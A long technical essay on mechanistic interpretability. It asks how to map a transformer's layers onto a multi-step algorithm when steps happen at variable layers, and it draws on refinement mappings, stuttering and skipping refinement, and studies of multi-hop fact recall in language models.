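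Aligned curves do not always reveal a step. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 neurons at once while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Activity rose steadily on average but fluctuated on single trials. Its variance and its correlation over time matched those expected from a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence.

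The distinction can also be hard to make from single cases. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes an attempt to classify individual trials of dopamine activity as ramps or steps. About half the trials fitted a ramp better and half a step. In a model with only 12 layers, a transition spread over two layers would be hard to tell from a sudden one.

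A single input may also go through several sudden changes that together look gradual. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, encountered this in a model learning addition. When they grouped examples by how their errors fell during training, they could tell only which digit the model was predicting. When they also separated the changes by direction in the model's weights, they could identify when the model learned to carry. For layers, the equivalent precaution is to measure each of the algorithm's variables separately on each input.

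Some models change less gradually than GPT-2 small. *All for One* (2025) found that when Llama-3-8B solves arithmetic problems, information moves to the last token mainly in layers 15 and 16. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applied the logit lens to the instruction-tuned version of the model on 1,000 addition problems and found that the correct sum first became the top prediction anywhere from layer 23 to layer 32. Yet a decoder could recover the sum by layers 17 and 18, so the later spread may come from preparing the output rather than from the addition. Swaps on individual problems around layers 15 to 18 would show whether the addition finishes at the same layer every time.

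## Stating an alignment that tolerates variable timing

A combined causal model groups the inputs at one layer but does not connect that layer to the next. An alignment that covers a whole run must require each abstract state to lead to the next by a legal step, while leaving open the layer at which the step happens. The closest precedent is in AI safety research.

### Jenner's agenda on abstractions of computations

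Erik Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*, wanted a general account of what it means to describe part of a network's algorithm and leave out the rest. He models a computation as a set of memory states with a function that performs one step, a test for whether the computation has finished, and functions that encode inputs and decode outputs. An abstraction is a function f from memory states to abstract states. It is consistent if there is an abstract step T such that

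f(step(m)) = T(f(m)) for every memory state m

Running one step of the full computation and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting first and then taking one abstract step. Jenner points out that this requirement pairs every full step with exactly one abstract step, although several full steps often correspond to a single abstract one.

The easier of the two cases in Jenner's appendix is a circuit, where each node computes a value from its parents and the computation works through the nodes in a fixed order. Jenner's abstraction treats a group of nodes as a single unit, which it labels "undefined" until every node in the group has a value. Most steps therefore change nothing in the abstract state, and the abstract values alone do not determine which step will complete a group. To fix this, Jenner adds a counter to the abstract state that records how far the computation has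 gone through the order. This works, though he finds it a bit inelegant.

A universal Turing machine, which simulates another machine M, is the hard case. M is a natural abstraction of the universal machine, but the universal machine takes several steps for each step of M, and Jenner was not sure that a trick similar to the circuit's counter would help. A counter suits the circuit because the order of the nodes is the same for every input. A universal machine usually moves back and forth along its tape, so the number of steps it needs depends on the tape's contents. Transformers with variable step timing resemble the universal machine more than the circuit.

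In the comments on the agenda, a reader proposed a looser equation. If the abstract step leads from f(a) to b, the full computation may take any number of steps from a to reach a state a′ with f(a′) = b. Jenner thought this reasonable, but noted that f must also assign an abstract state, presumably f(a), to everything between a and a′, which may be impossible for some computations. He preferred to let the abstraction include a rule for when to apply f. He added that the more important practical question might be how to search for such a rule efficiently, even for circuits.

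The commenter replied that f could be undefined for intermediate states, as long as each one leads to a state where f is defined. For deterministic computations, this is equivalent to defining f everywhere and adding a "not yet b" copy of each abstract state b, which leads only to b.

As first stated, the commenter's rule is looser than stuttering. It would accept a run that goes through "the question, s1, the question, s1, the answer", because each state's successor appears somewhere later in the run. A refinement mapping would reject this run, because going from s1 back to the question is neither a legal step nor a stuttering step. An alignment should reject it too, because the algorithm never undoes a lookup and repeats it.

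### Three conditions on an ordinary run

Let L be the number of layers, k the number of steps in the algorithm, and x(0) the residual stream before the first layer. The function T takes each abstract state to the next and leaves only the finished state unchanged. For each layer l the analyst supplies a reading function gl, and R(l) = gl(x(l)) is the abstract state after that layer. An ordinary run has to meet three conditions:

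1. Start: R(0) is the algorithm's start state for the input.
2. Step: after every layer, R(l) = R(l−1) or R(l) = T(R(l−1)).
3. Arrival: R(L) is the finished state, and its answer is the network's output.

Conditions 1 and 2 apply Abadi and Lamport's second and third conditions to layers. Each layer may have its own reading function because the layer's number is part of the layer state. Condition 3 includes their requirement that the mapping preserve what is visible (here, the output) and replaces their separate argument about progress.

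Condition 2 allows at most one algorithm step per layer, so it excludes skipping, and k cannot be larger than L. Within that limit, the steps can occur at any layers. There are 15 ways to place two steps in six layers, and 496 ways to place them in 32. The earlier six-layer network uses two of those 15 placements, (2, 4) for group A and (4, 6) for group B. The same reading function works for both groups at every layer. It returns the answer if the answer slot is full, s1 if only the s1 slot is full, and the question otherwise.

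An analyst can address Jenner's worry about intermediate states by leaving the reading undefined for some layer states and comparing each defined reading with the last defined one before it. These gaps cannot skip a step of the algorithm, because successive defined readings must differ by at most one step. A run through k steps therefore still needs at least k + 1 defined readings.

Condition 3 forces the algorithm to advance, as the rank does in Manolios's rule. The number of layers left, L − l, is also a rank, since it falls by one at every layer, but it does not force a step because the run can end before one occurs. If every reading function returned the start state, the rank would fall from 6 to 0 over six layers, and the run would meet conditions 1 and 2 without a single step of the algorithm.

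Manolios's rule leads to the same condition if we assume that the network repeats its last state forever, as verification researchers do for programs that finish. Repeating a state does not lower the rank, so the repetition has to be a legal step of the algorithm. T changes every state except the finished one, so the repetition is legal only in the finished state.

### Why readings alone are too weak

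Almost any algorithm can meet these three conditions. Suppose a six-layer network answers the question about Imagine by association and never represents John Lennon, but every layer state still determines which question it came from. The analyst can then choose reading functions that recover the question and run the algorithm themselves:

gl(x(l)) = the abstract state after min(l, k) steps of the algorithm on the question recovered from x(l)

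After layer 1, the reading function looks up the performer and returns "John Lennon". After layer 2 and every later layer, it returns "Yoko Ono", which matches the network's output. All three conditions hold, even though the network performed neither lookup.

The same construction works for any algorithm that gives the right outputs and has no more steps than the network has layers. The timing is also arbitrary, because the reading functions could perform the two lookups at any of the 15 pairs of layers, and at a different pair for each question.

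The construction depends on the layer state keeping enough information about the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) makes the same assumption in its theorem on unrestricted maps, and its limitations section lists this as one of the stronger assumptions. The assumption is plausible for transformers, where different inputs should rarely produce the same layer state.

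Jenner describes a simpler version, which he calls a black box. The function f runs the rest of the computation and returns the final output, and T does nothing. His equation then holds for every computation. A less obvious example is a circuit that combines many true-or-false inputs with a tree of AND gates. After each step, f takes the AND of all the values the circuit still needs. The result is always the final output, so T again does nothing. The abstraction tolerates trees of any depth, but only because its state never changes. Unlike the black box, it doesn't hold for every circuit, since a NOT gate in the tree would make the value flip on some inputs.

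Jenner suggests excluding useless abstractions by requiring them to be small and to predict the parts of the output one cares about. The two-hop lookup is already small and predicts the whole answer. All the complexity is in the reading functions, as in Manolios's example of a map that turns natural numbers into primes. A size limit would help only if it also applied to those functions.

### Swaps that continue the algorithm

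To test the readings with interchange interventions, the analyst needs to know which part of the layer state to overwrite, as well as how to read it. Each variable therefore gets its own place at each layer, such as a slot or a linear subspace, and its reading depends only on that place. Places at the same layer do not overlap. With these in hand, the analyst can add a fourth condition:

4. Continuation: suppose the base and the source both hold a variable v after layer l, and the analyst overwrites the base's place for v with the source's. The abstract state is then the base's state with the source's value of v, and the remaining layers meet conditions 2 and 3 from there.

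For example, suppose that after layer l the base holds "John Lennon, spouse" and the source holds "Steven Spielberg, birthplace". After s1 is swapped, the base should hold "Steven Spielberg, spouse". The readings may keep that value for any number of layers, but must then change to "Kate Capshaw" by layer L. The spouse lookup may take one layer or four, even if it took two in the original run.

Condition 4 combines the swap from causal abstraction with the freedom to repeat states from stuttering. It is stricter than perfect IIA on the same pairs because it also covers the readings after every intermediate layer, while IIA compares only outputs.

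Condition 4 rules out readings that place the network at an earlier step than it has reached. In the six-layer network, group A has the answer after layer 4, but the words of the question may still be in the stream. A reading function could then compute "John Lennon" from "Imagine" and "performer" and place the network at s1, with the spouse lookup still to come. If the analyst overwrites those two values with "Jaws" and "director", the network still outputs "Yoko Ono" because it has already done both lookups, so the reading fails the test.

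A reading can pass the swap test even if it reports a step that the network has not yet performed. After layer 1, the network has not looked anything up, but the same reading function would again return "John Lennon". Overwriting the same two values would now lead to "Kate Capshaw", because the network itself then looks up the director. Swaps can therefore refute a claim that places a step too late, but refuting a claim that places it too early requires limits on what the reading function may compute.

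Lagging readings can also pass if the analyst may use any nonlinear map to find the places. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested such maps on judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal) and on indirect object identification, where a model has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. The learned maps reached nearly perfect IIA even in networks with random weights, and they also worked on test data not used to learn them. The strength of Condition 4 therefore depends on how tightly the maps are restricted.

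### The padded algorithm

Condition 4 covers only pairs in which both runs hold the same variable after the same layer. In the six-layer network with two equal groups, this is never more than a quarter of the pairs for s1. The padded algorithm covers every pair by making the timing part of the algorithm. It has a state variable S(l) and a waiting bit w(l) for each layer:

S(0) = the start state

S(l) = S(l−1) if w(l) = 1

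S(l) = T(S(l−1)) if w(l) = 0

The output is the answer in S(L). For group A, the bits for layers 1 to 6 are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. For group B, they are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

This is an ordinary causal model without cycles. The analyst aligns S(1) with a place after layer 1, S(2) with a place after layer 2, and so on, using the same places for every input. The definition of constructive abstraction then applies unchanged. A swap at a single layer now has a counterpart in the algorithm, which it didn't have when the analyst merged all six layers into one cell for s1. The analyst does not need to find the waiting bits in the network, because marginalization can remove them.

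A mistimed swap can now count as a match. If the analyst puts an unfinished state into a run with too few steps left, the padded algorithm ends without an answer, and the network should do the same. To score such cases, the analyst must decide in advance which network outputs count as "no answer".

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) uses a similar device called a stuttering variable. (TLA+ is Lamport's specification language.) The variable is a counter. While it has the special value "top", the system takes real steps. While it holds a positive number, each step lowers the counter and changes nothing else. The starting number may depend on the system's current state. In group A, for instance, the counter would start at 1 after the first lookup, which gives one waiting layer before the second.

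Lamport and Merz add this variable to an implementation that takes too few steps. In their example, a clock that shows only hours implements one with hours and minutes once it has 59 waiting steps before each change of hour. The padded algorithm instead has the waiting steps in the abstract description. They are harmless in both cases, because hiding the counter gives back the original specification, and removing the waiting steps from a padded algorithm gives back the original algorithm.

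*Variational Temporal Abstraction* (2019) describes a neural sequence model with the same choice between copying and stepping. At each moment, the model computes a new high-level state if a binary indicator shows that a subsequence has just ended, and otherwise copies the old state. When it predicts the future, it can skip the copies and jump from one high-level state to the next. The indicator is built into this model, whereas an analyst has to find out whether a transformer behaves as if it had one.

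Exact agreement is unlikely in a trained network. Another commenter on Jenner's agenda estimated only a 20% chance that safety results that depend on exact abstractions would be useful. Jenner agreed that nearly all abstractions leak in practice but thought the exact case was worth studying first, as long as its lessons carried over. The padded algorithm already supports graded scores. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a probability distribution over interventions, a measure of similarity between complete settings of the variables, and a statistic such as the average. An analyst can therefore score the state after every layer, whereas IIA would score only the output.

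### Waiting bits set by the input or by the current state

The padded algorithm is incomplete until the analyst specifies what sets the waiting bits. They may depend on the input; for example, the wording of a question might determine which layers do the lookups, regardless of which entity the network currently represents. Or they may depend on the current abstract state, so that a layer performs the spouse lookup as soon as it receives a person whose spouse it can retrieve. In both cases, the bits may also depend on the layer's number.

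Geiger and colleagues' original model of bubble sort, with one row of variables per pass, works in the second way. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 after one pass, and all later rows repeat it. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 and only then 1, 2, 3. A row repeats the previous one exactly when the previous one is already sorted, because a pass over an unsorted list always changes it. All the repeats therefore come at the end, whereas a transformer may also wait between steps.

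Each transformer layer computes its output from the stream, so the layer state always determines whether the layer waits. The two rules differ in where the relevant information is. If the input sets the bits, the information is outside the location for S(l), so a swap leaves the base's information unchanged. If the state sets the bits, the information is inside that location and moves with the swap.

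Suppose the base is the question about Imagine, a slow one whose lookups finish after layers 4 and 6. The source is "The spouse of the director of Jaws is", a fast one whose lookups finish after layers 1 and 2. The answer to both is a spouse. After layer 1, the analyst copies the whole abstract state from the source to the base. The two rules then predict different runs.

| After layer | Base without a swap | Swapped, input sets the bits | Swapped, state sets the bits |
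|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Steven Spielberg | Steven Spielberg |
| 2 | the question | Steven Spielberg | Kate Capshaw |
| 3 | the question | Steven Spielberg | Kate Capshaw |
| 4 | John Lennon | Kate Capshaw | Kate Capshaw |
| 5 | John Lennon | Kate Capshaw | Kate Capshaw |
| 6 | Yoko Ono | Kate Capshaw | Kate Capshaw |

If the input sets the bits, the base keeps its own schedule. Its next step, at layer 4, looks up Spielberg's spouse, so the step at layer 6 changes nothing. If the state sets the bits, the base follows the source's schedule and reaches the answer after layer 2. The timings (2, 4) and (4, 6) from the earlier network would not distinguish the two rules, because both would predict an answer at layer 4 after a swap at layer 2.

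Both rules give the same output in this example, so IIA cannot distinguish them. A score that includes every layer can, because the predicted states agree at only three of the five layers after the swap. The analyst could also make a second swap in the same run, overwriting s1 after layer 3 with its value from a third question whose bridge entity, a person, is in s1 at that point. If the input sets the bits, the spouse lookup has not happened yet, so the output changes to the new person's spouse. If the state sets them, the lookup has already happened, so the output stays "Kate Capshaw".

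If the two questions are exchanged, so that the slow one about Imagine is the source and the fast one about Jaws is the base, a single swap distinguishes the rules. After layer 1, the source has not looked anything up, so the base receives the question about Imagine. If the input sets the bits, the base has only one step left, at layer 2, so it reaches John Lennon but not his spouse. If the state sets the bits, the run follows the source's schedule, reaching Lennon at layer 4 and ending with "Yoko Ono" at layer 6.

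Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments are similar to the first of these swaps, since they give an early layer a vector that has already passed through later ones. A corrected answer shows that the remaining layers could finish the task from there. But both rules predict this, so the corrections do not show which rule the models follow.

These predictions hold only if the swap copies the whole abstract state. In the earlier six-layer example, the analyst copied only the s1 slot, so a slow base kept its own question and still output "Yoko Ono". This result is weak evidence about what sets the waiting bits, because a base that holds its own question and another question's bridge entity is not in any state of the algorithm.

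The second rule can also be tested on ordinary runs. If the state and the layer's number alone set the bits, two runs with the same abstract state after the same layer must finish at the same layer. An analyst could compare questions that ask for John Lennon's spouse but identify him through different songs, choosing ones where the first lookup finishes at the same layer. If the answers then appear at different layers, something outside the abstract state affects the timing. The analyst can either let the input set the bits or add the missing information to the state.

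### Timing that depends on later layers

An analyst usually needs later layers to measure step timing. To tell whether a value is ready after layer 3, they swap it and check the output, or check that it stays readable at layers 4 and 5. If they set the bit w(3) from such measurements, it acts like a prophecy variable, because its value depends on what the network does later.

This causes no contradiction in an ordinary run, because the network is deterministic and the state after layer 3 already determines when the next lookup will finish. Extracting that information may take a complicated reading function, but it is present, unlike in Abadi and Lamport's system that displays ten values, where the implementation's state contained no information about the values to come.

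A swap changes what follows, so the recorded timing may no longer be correct. In the last table, the analyst would have recorded lookups at layers 4 and 6 for the base. This record also fits the swapped run if the input sets the bits, but it is wrong from layer 2 on if the state sets them. The analyst could measure the timing again after each swap, but if they also use that swap to test the algorithm, the test becomes circular because they could explain any failure by changing the timing.

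Lamport and Merz avoid a related problem with a strict rule. In its simplest form, a prophecy variable can start with any permitted value, and it can take any permitted value again after each event it predicts. The variable therefore cannot rule out anything the original system could do. An analyst who discards every run that fits no timing breaks this rule, because the remaining runs were selected to agree with the algorithm.

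They also show how a requirement about the future can restrict an earlier choice. In their example, a system sends integers and a prophecy variable predicts the next one. The variable may also predict something that is not an integer, in which case the system halts because nothing it can send matches the prediction. If the specification also requires the system never to halt, it rules out that prediction.

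Condition 3 does the same to waiting bits that an analyst chooses freely. With two steps and six layers, condition 2 allows the network to wait at each of the first five layers. That would leave only one layer for two steps, so condition 3 rules out the fifth wait.

Lamport and Merz accept such specifications as tools in a proof, because no one has to build the system they describe. But they say never to use them to describe how a system works. A padded algorithm is meant to describe how a network works, so the rule for its waiting bits should use only the input, the current state and the layer's number. The analyst can still use later layers to find that rule, as long as they test it on other inputs and swaps.

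## Layers that perform several steps at once or out of order

An alignment with variable timing requires each layer to either wait or complete one step of the algorithm. A network in which a single layer completes both the performer lookup and the spouse lookup does not qualify, even if its answers are always right. Stuttering similarly allows an implementation to be slower than its specification but never faster. The opposite of stuttering is skipping, where one implementation step performs several abstract steps.

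### Skipping refinement

*Skipping Refinement* (Jain and Manolios, 2015) introduced a form of refinement in which an implementation can take several steps to match one step of the specification, or one step to match several. Its main example is a program that simulates scheduled events. The program's state consists of the current time, the events still to come, and the values of some variables. The specification executes an event if one is due and otherwise advances the time by 1. The implementation jumps to the time of the next event and executes it in the same step.

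Suppose event 1 is due at time 0 and event 2 at time 2.

| Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|
| Time 0, no event executed | Time 0, no event executed |
| Time 0, event 1 executed | Time 0, event 1 executed |
| Time 1, event 1 executed | (skipped) |
| Time 2, event 1 executed | (skipped) |
| Time 2, both events executed | Time 2, both events executed |

The implementation's second step covers three steps of the specification. It visibly changes the time, so it isn't a stuttering step, and no single step of the specification has the same effect. A proof that allows only stuttering therefore fails.

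Jain and Manolios's skipping simulation relaxes how stuttering simulation matches segments of two paths. The states in an implementation segment must be related only to the first state of the matching abstract segment, not to all of its states, so the remaining abstract states are skipped.

As with stuttering, there is an equivalent rule about single steps. In its simplest form, where r(s) is the abstract state assigned to s, every implementation step from s to u has to satisfy one of two conditions:

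(a) r(u) = r(s) and rank(u) < rank(s), or

(b) the specification can get from r(s) to r(u) in one or more steps.

Manolios's earlier rule allowed exactly one step in (b). Its full version also had a case in which the specification takes a step while the implementation does not. Jain and Manolios prove that allowing skipping makes this case redundant.

One system can both stutter and skip. In *Proving Skipping Refinement with ACL2s*, Jain and Manolios (2015) verify a machine that stores instructions in a buffer before executing them on a stack. If the buffer has room for three instructions and the program begins with three "push" instructions, the machine fills the buffer over three steps while the stack stays the same. When it reaches "top", which reads the stack, it executes all three at once. A map that only hides the buffer would fail because the program counter has already moved past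 instructions that have not yet affected the stack.

*Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) applies skipping refinement to processors that can complete several instructions in one clock cycle. The designer supplies one function that gives the number of specification steps for each processor step, and another that limits how long the processor can wait. Both numbers are bounded because the hardware has a finite number of pipeline stages and can complete only a limited number of instructions per cycle. A verification tool can then run the specification for a known number of steps instead of searching for a match.

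### Adding steps to the implementation instead

Lamport and Merz keep the ordinary refinement mapping and use their stuttering variable, a counter, to slow the implementation down. The mapping can read the counter, so for the clock that shows only hours, it gets the missing minutes from the counter.

The number of added steps can vary. In an example from Lamport and Merz, some processes write values to a shared memory and others read them. In the specification, each read includes an internal step that fetches the value. The system they compare with it has no such step, so they add one after a write for each waiting reader that will return the new contents. A prophecy variable predicts which readers those are. One write in the system can therefore match a write followed by any finite number of these internal steps in the specification.

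The same method works for a network in which layer 3 performs both lookups. The analyst adds one imaginary step after that layer.

| Moment | Counter | Abstract state |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | top | the question |
| After layer 3 | 1 | s1 |
| After the added step | top | the answer |

The layer state is the same in the last two rows, so only the counter determines which abstract state the mapping returns. The mapping has to return John Lennon at a moment that exists only in the proof. If the network stored "spouse of the performer" as one relation, it never represented Lennon, and the mapping must derive him from the question. There is also nothing in the network to swap at that moment, so interchange interventions can test the states on either side of a skip but not the states inside it.

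Some layers only appear to skip a state. In most transformers, each layer's attention finishes before its MLP begins, so the analyst can read and swap the residual stream between the two. If the intermediate state s1 is present there, the layer performed two ordinary steps.

### Why a shallow network can skip steps

There is a theoretical reason to expect skipping in transformers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which are machines with a finite set of states Q that read one symbol at a time. The state after symbol t is

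q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

where σ(t) is the symbol and δ is the machine's rule for moving between states. The obvious way to simulate T symbols is to use T layers, one per step. But Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that for every finite automaton and every length T, there is a transformer that computes all T states with

- depth O(log T)
- embedding dimension and attention width O(|Q|)
- MLP width O(|Q|²)

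where |Q| is the number of states and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

The method composes functions instead of following states. Each symbol defines a function from the old state to the new one. Given eight symbols with functions f1 to f8, a network can combine neighboring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each level of pairing may take more than one layer.

| Level | Function held at the last position | States known across all positions |
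|---|---|---|
| 0 | f8 | q(1) |
| 1 | f7, then f8 | q(1) and q(2) |
| 2 | f5 to f8 | q(1) to q(4) |
| 3 | f1 to f8 | q(1) to q(8) |

The three levels complete one, two and four new steps. With 16 symbols, a fourth level would complete eight, so no fixed limit on the number of skipped steps works for every input length. The combined functions also have no counterpart in the step-by-step algorithm. The function for f5 to f8 gives the final state for every possible state after f4, before the network has computed which one applies.

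For many automata, the depth need not grow with T. One layer can tell whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones, because attention adds them up and the MLP takes the remainder after division by 2. Liu, Ash and colleagues extend this to all "solvable" automata, which exclude those containing certain complicated groups, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. The depth is then O(|Q|² log |Q|), but the width grows at least exponentially with |Q|, and part of it also grows with T. For automata that are not solvable, constant depth is impossible with polynomial width and O(log T) bits of precision unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and most researchers expect that they are not.

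A network could also memorize the result of every block of steps. If √T layers each perform √T steps this way, without using any structure in the automaton, the width must grow at least in proportion to the number of possible symbols raised to the power √T. With 100 steps and ten symbols, that is on the order of ten billion.

These results apply less directly to chains of facts, where the automaton's states are entities and its symbols are relations. Yao and colleagues' data has 500 invented people, so |Q|² is 250,000, while an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units. A narrower shortcut may exist, since the theorem gives only one construction, but Yao and colleagues' small models needed about one more layer for each additional hop. Skipping seems more likely in tasks with few states, such as tracking whether a count is even.

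Liu, Ash and colleagues also found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training on a wide range of automata. These shortcuts often failed on sequence lengths not seen in training. When the researchers trained networks to write out intermediate states and to favor recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step solution instead.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

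A result can also appear before the value it is supposed to depend on. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues looked for this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They kept only the questions where the model correctly answered both the whole question and each individual fact. This left 408 questions for GPT-J (only 42 with four hops) and 1,214 for Llama 3 (275 with four hops). They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the subject (such as "Imagine") and at the last token of the question.

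| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On average, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity only for four-hop questions in Llama 3. Liu and colleagues also count cases where it becomes readable before a later bridge entity. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, for example, the second bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 7.41 on average, well after the answer became readable at the last token.

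Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, which may happen to contain a common name, such as a country. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. When they ranked all outputs together, the four-hop answer in Llama 3 appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge entity at 5.93. When they ranked outputs separately for each question, the layers were 5.10 and 5.88. The order is still reversed, but the gap shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8.

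Averages can hide reversals on individual questions, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers in Llama 3 on each question where both entities were readable.

| Hops | Questions | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge entity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 5% | 57% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

So some two-hop questions show reversals, although the averages do not. Many of these reversals could be decoding errors, since two unrelated random layers would come in either order about equally often. Decoding errors explain the four-hop result less easily, but noise could still explain it if the answers to longer questions are common names more often than the first bridge entities are.

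To test whether the early answer matters, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding, recorded the damaged activity, and copied it into a normal run at one token and layer. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers at the last tokens had more effect than damage at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, damage at the last tokens had much less effect than damage at the subject. GPT-J therefore provides the clearest evidence that early activity at the last tokens matters, but the clearest reversal appears in a different model. The damage also removed information about the subject in general, so even the GPT-J result does not show that the model was using an early answer.

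Liu and colleagues propose that a model reaches its answer by several routes at once:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question), summed over all routes

A model can answer a question by two routes, one that goes through the bridge entities and one that recalls the answer directly. The direct route has been compared to an intuition that can influence the final choice. In these models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so an early answer at the last token cannot affect the lookups at the subject. Both routes can therefore operate on the same question, and an alignment may describe one correctly without describing the other.

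### Latent steps without a full sequence of intermediates

If a model skips steps because it has too few layers, more computation should bring the missing intermediates back. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) provides evidence on this from CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in vectors instead of words. The model learns to answer both after writing out each intermediate result as text and after producing a fixed number of vectors, called latent steps. Training makes its internal state just before the answer similar in both cases. Each latent step passes through all the model's layers, so it adds depth.

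Their model has three layers and uses six latent steps by default. It receives a list of numbers and computes

s(1) = x(1)

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. Every intermediate result is known, and each depends on the one before.

With two updates, the model behaved much as a step-by-step account predicts. The intermediate result s(2) was readable at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan changed x(2) in the input and then restored the original activity at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered up to 100% of the answers, compared with about 80% at the first latent step and up to about 70% at the second. Restoring it at the third step or later recovered none, although s(2) was still readable there. The last number, x(3), reached the answer position without going through the latent steps. With three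 updates, both intermediate results appeared.

With 4, 5, 7, 9 or 31 updates, only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two, was reliably readable. For 31 updates, six latent steps with three layers each give only 18 layer passes, too few for one update per pass. But lack of depth does not fully explain the missing earlier results, because they still did not appear when Liang and Pan tried up to 20 latent steps, which give 60 passes.

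Their explanation is that the model can discard much of the history. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns the 50 possible values of s into only five, so most of the information about the previous value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so the answer depends on the full history. Accuracy dropped sharply on prime moduli, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. However, 20 of the 29 merging multipliers for modulus 50 only halve the number of possible values, so the model still needs some summary of the earlier numbers.

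Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary functions on a finite set of states, which turns the task into simulating a finite automaton. A network that composed these functions, as Liu, Ash and colleagues describe, would also lack readable intermediate states. However, Liang and Pan tried to decode only states, not composed functions, so the missing intermediate states are consistent with merged steps but don't establish that the network merged them.

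### Independent, merged and inverted steps

An alignment that requires one step at a time can fail for three reasons, and each needs a different response.

The simplest reason for steps to happen out of order is that they are independent. The algorithm that checks four bits compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. Either pair can come first. The analyst can record the abstract state as the set of variables that are complete, and let a layer add a variable only if its parents in the causal model were already in the set. This gives a partial order that allows two of the six possible orders of the three comparisons, so a network could still fail to match it. If both pairs finish in the same layer, the analyst can let a layer add several independent variables at once.

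Many processors also execute instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready. They then commit the results, or record them as final, in the original order. Walter and colleagues use a refinement map that includes only committed results, so it ignores work done early until it is committed. An analyst could likewise ignore a value until the network uses it.

Ignoring a value computed early is safe only if the value has no other effect. In the Meltdown attack, a processor loads secret data before it has checked whether the program may read it. The processor later discards the data, but a trace remains in its cache (a small, fast memory), and another program can use the trace to work out the secret. Walter and colleagues detect this by adding an instruction that reports whether an address is in the cache. With that instruction, a vulnerable processor no longer refines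 its specification. For a network, the equivalent check is to change the early value and see whether the output changes.

Merged steps call for a bounded skip. If B is the largest number of steps that one layer may complete, the step condition becomes

R(l) = T^j(R(l−1)) for some j from 0 to B

where R(l) is the abstract state after layer l and T^j means j steps of the algorithm. B = 1 gives the original condition. A larger B also allows an algorithm with more steps than the network has layers, up to B steps per layer.

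An inverted order is a more serious problem for the step-by-step account. Suppose the answer is complete after layer 4 and s1 after layer 6. A partial order does not allow this, because the answer depends on s1 in the algorithm. Allowing larger skips does not explain it either, because the state would have to go from the answer back to s1. If the measurements are right, the network reached that answer without s1, and the step-by-step account is wrong for that route, though it may still be right for another route in the same network.

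The measurements could be wrong, however, because the decoder may have produced the answer by chance or missed s1 at an earlier layer. Liu and colleagues compared layers at only two token positions, so in the reversals they found, the bridge entity could still have appeared first at another position.

### How large a skip to allow

The choice of B determines how much the alignment claims. Four steps can fit into six layers in the following numbers of ways.

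| Most steps per layer | Possible timings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 126 |

More generally, an algorithm with k steps must pass through at least ⌈k/B⌉ − 1 intermediate states, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A four-step algorithm therefore has at least one intermediate state when B = 2, but may have none when B = 4, because one layer may perform all four steps.

Without any limit on skips, the claim is only that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs. The analyst can define just two readings, the start state before the first layer and the network's output after the last. The step condition then requires

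T^k(R(0)) = R(L)

where L is the number of layers. The left side is the algorithm's answer and the right side is the network's, so the condition holds whenever they agree. Nothing in it refers to John Lennon. An algorithm that lists every married couple and then picks the one containing the performer would pass equally well. Readings that ran the algorithm themselves could already meet the original conditions, but here the readings do not even have to do that.

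Unlimited skips can also hide a lack of progress. A clock stuck at 11 satisfies Jain and Manolios's rule for a 12-hour clock, because each tick can count as the 12 steps that take the specification from 11 back to 11. Letting each tick match at most 11 steps excludes the stuck clock.

The event simulator can skip any length of time, since the next event may be any distance away. Its refinement claim is still informative because the map leaves the time and variables unchanged, so the proof compares the full state after every event. In a transformer, by contrast, the analyst chooses the readings, and only the output is fixed in advance.

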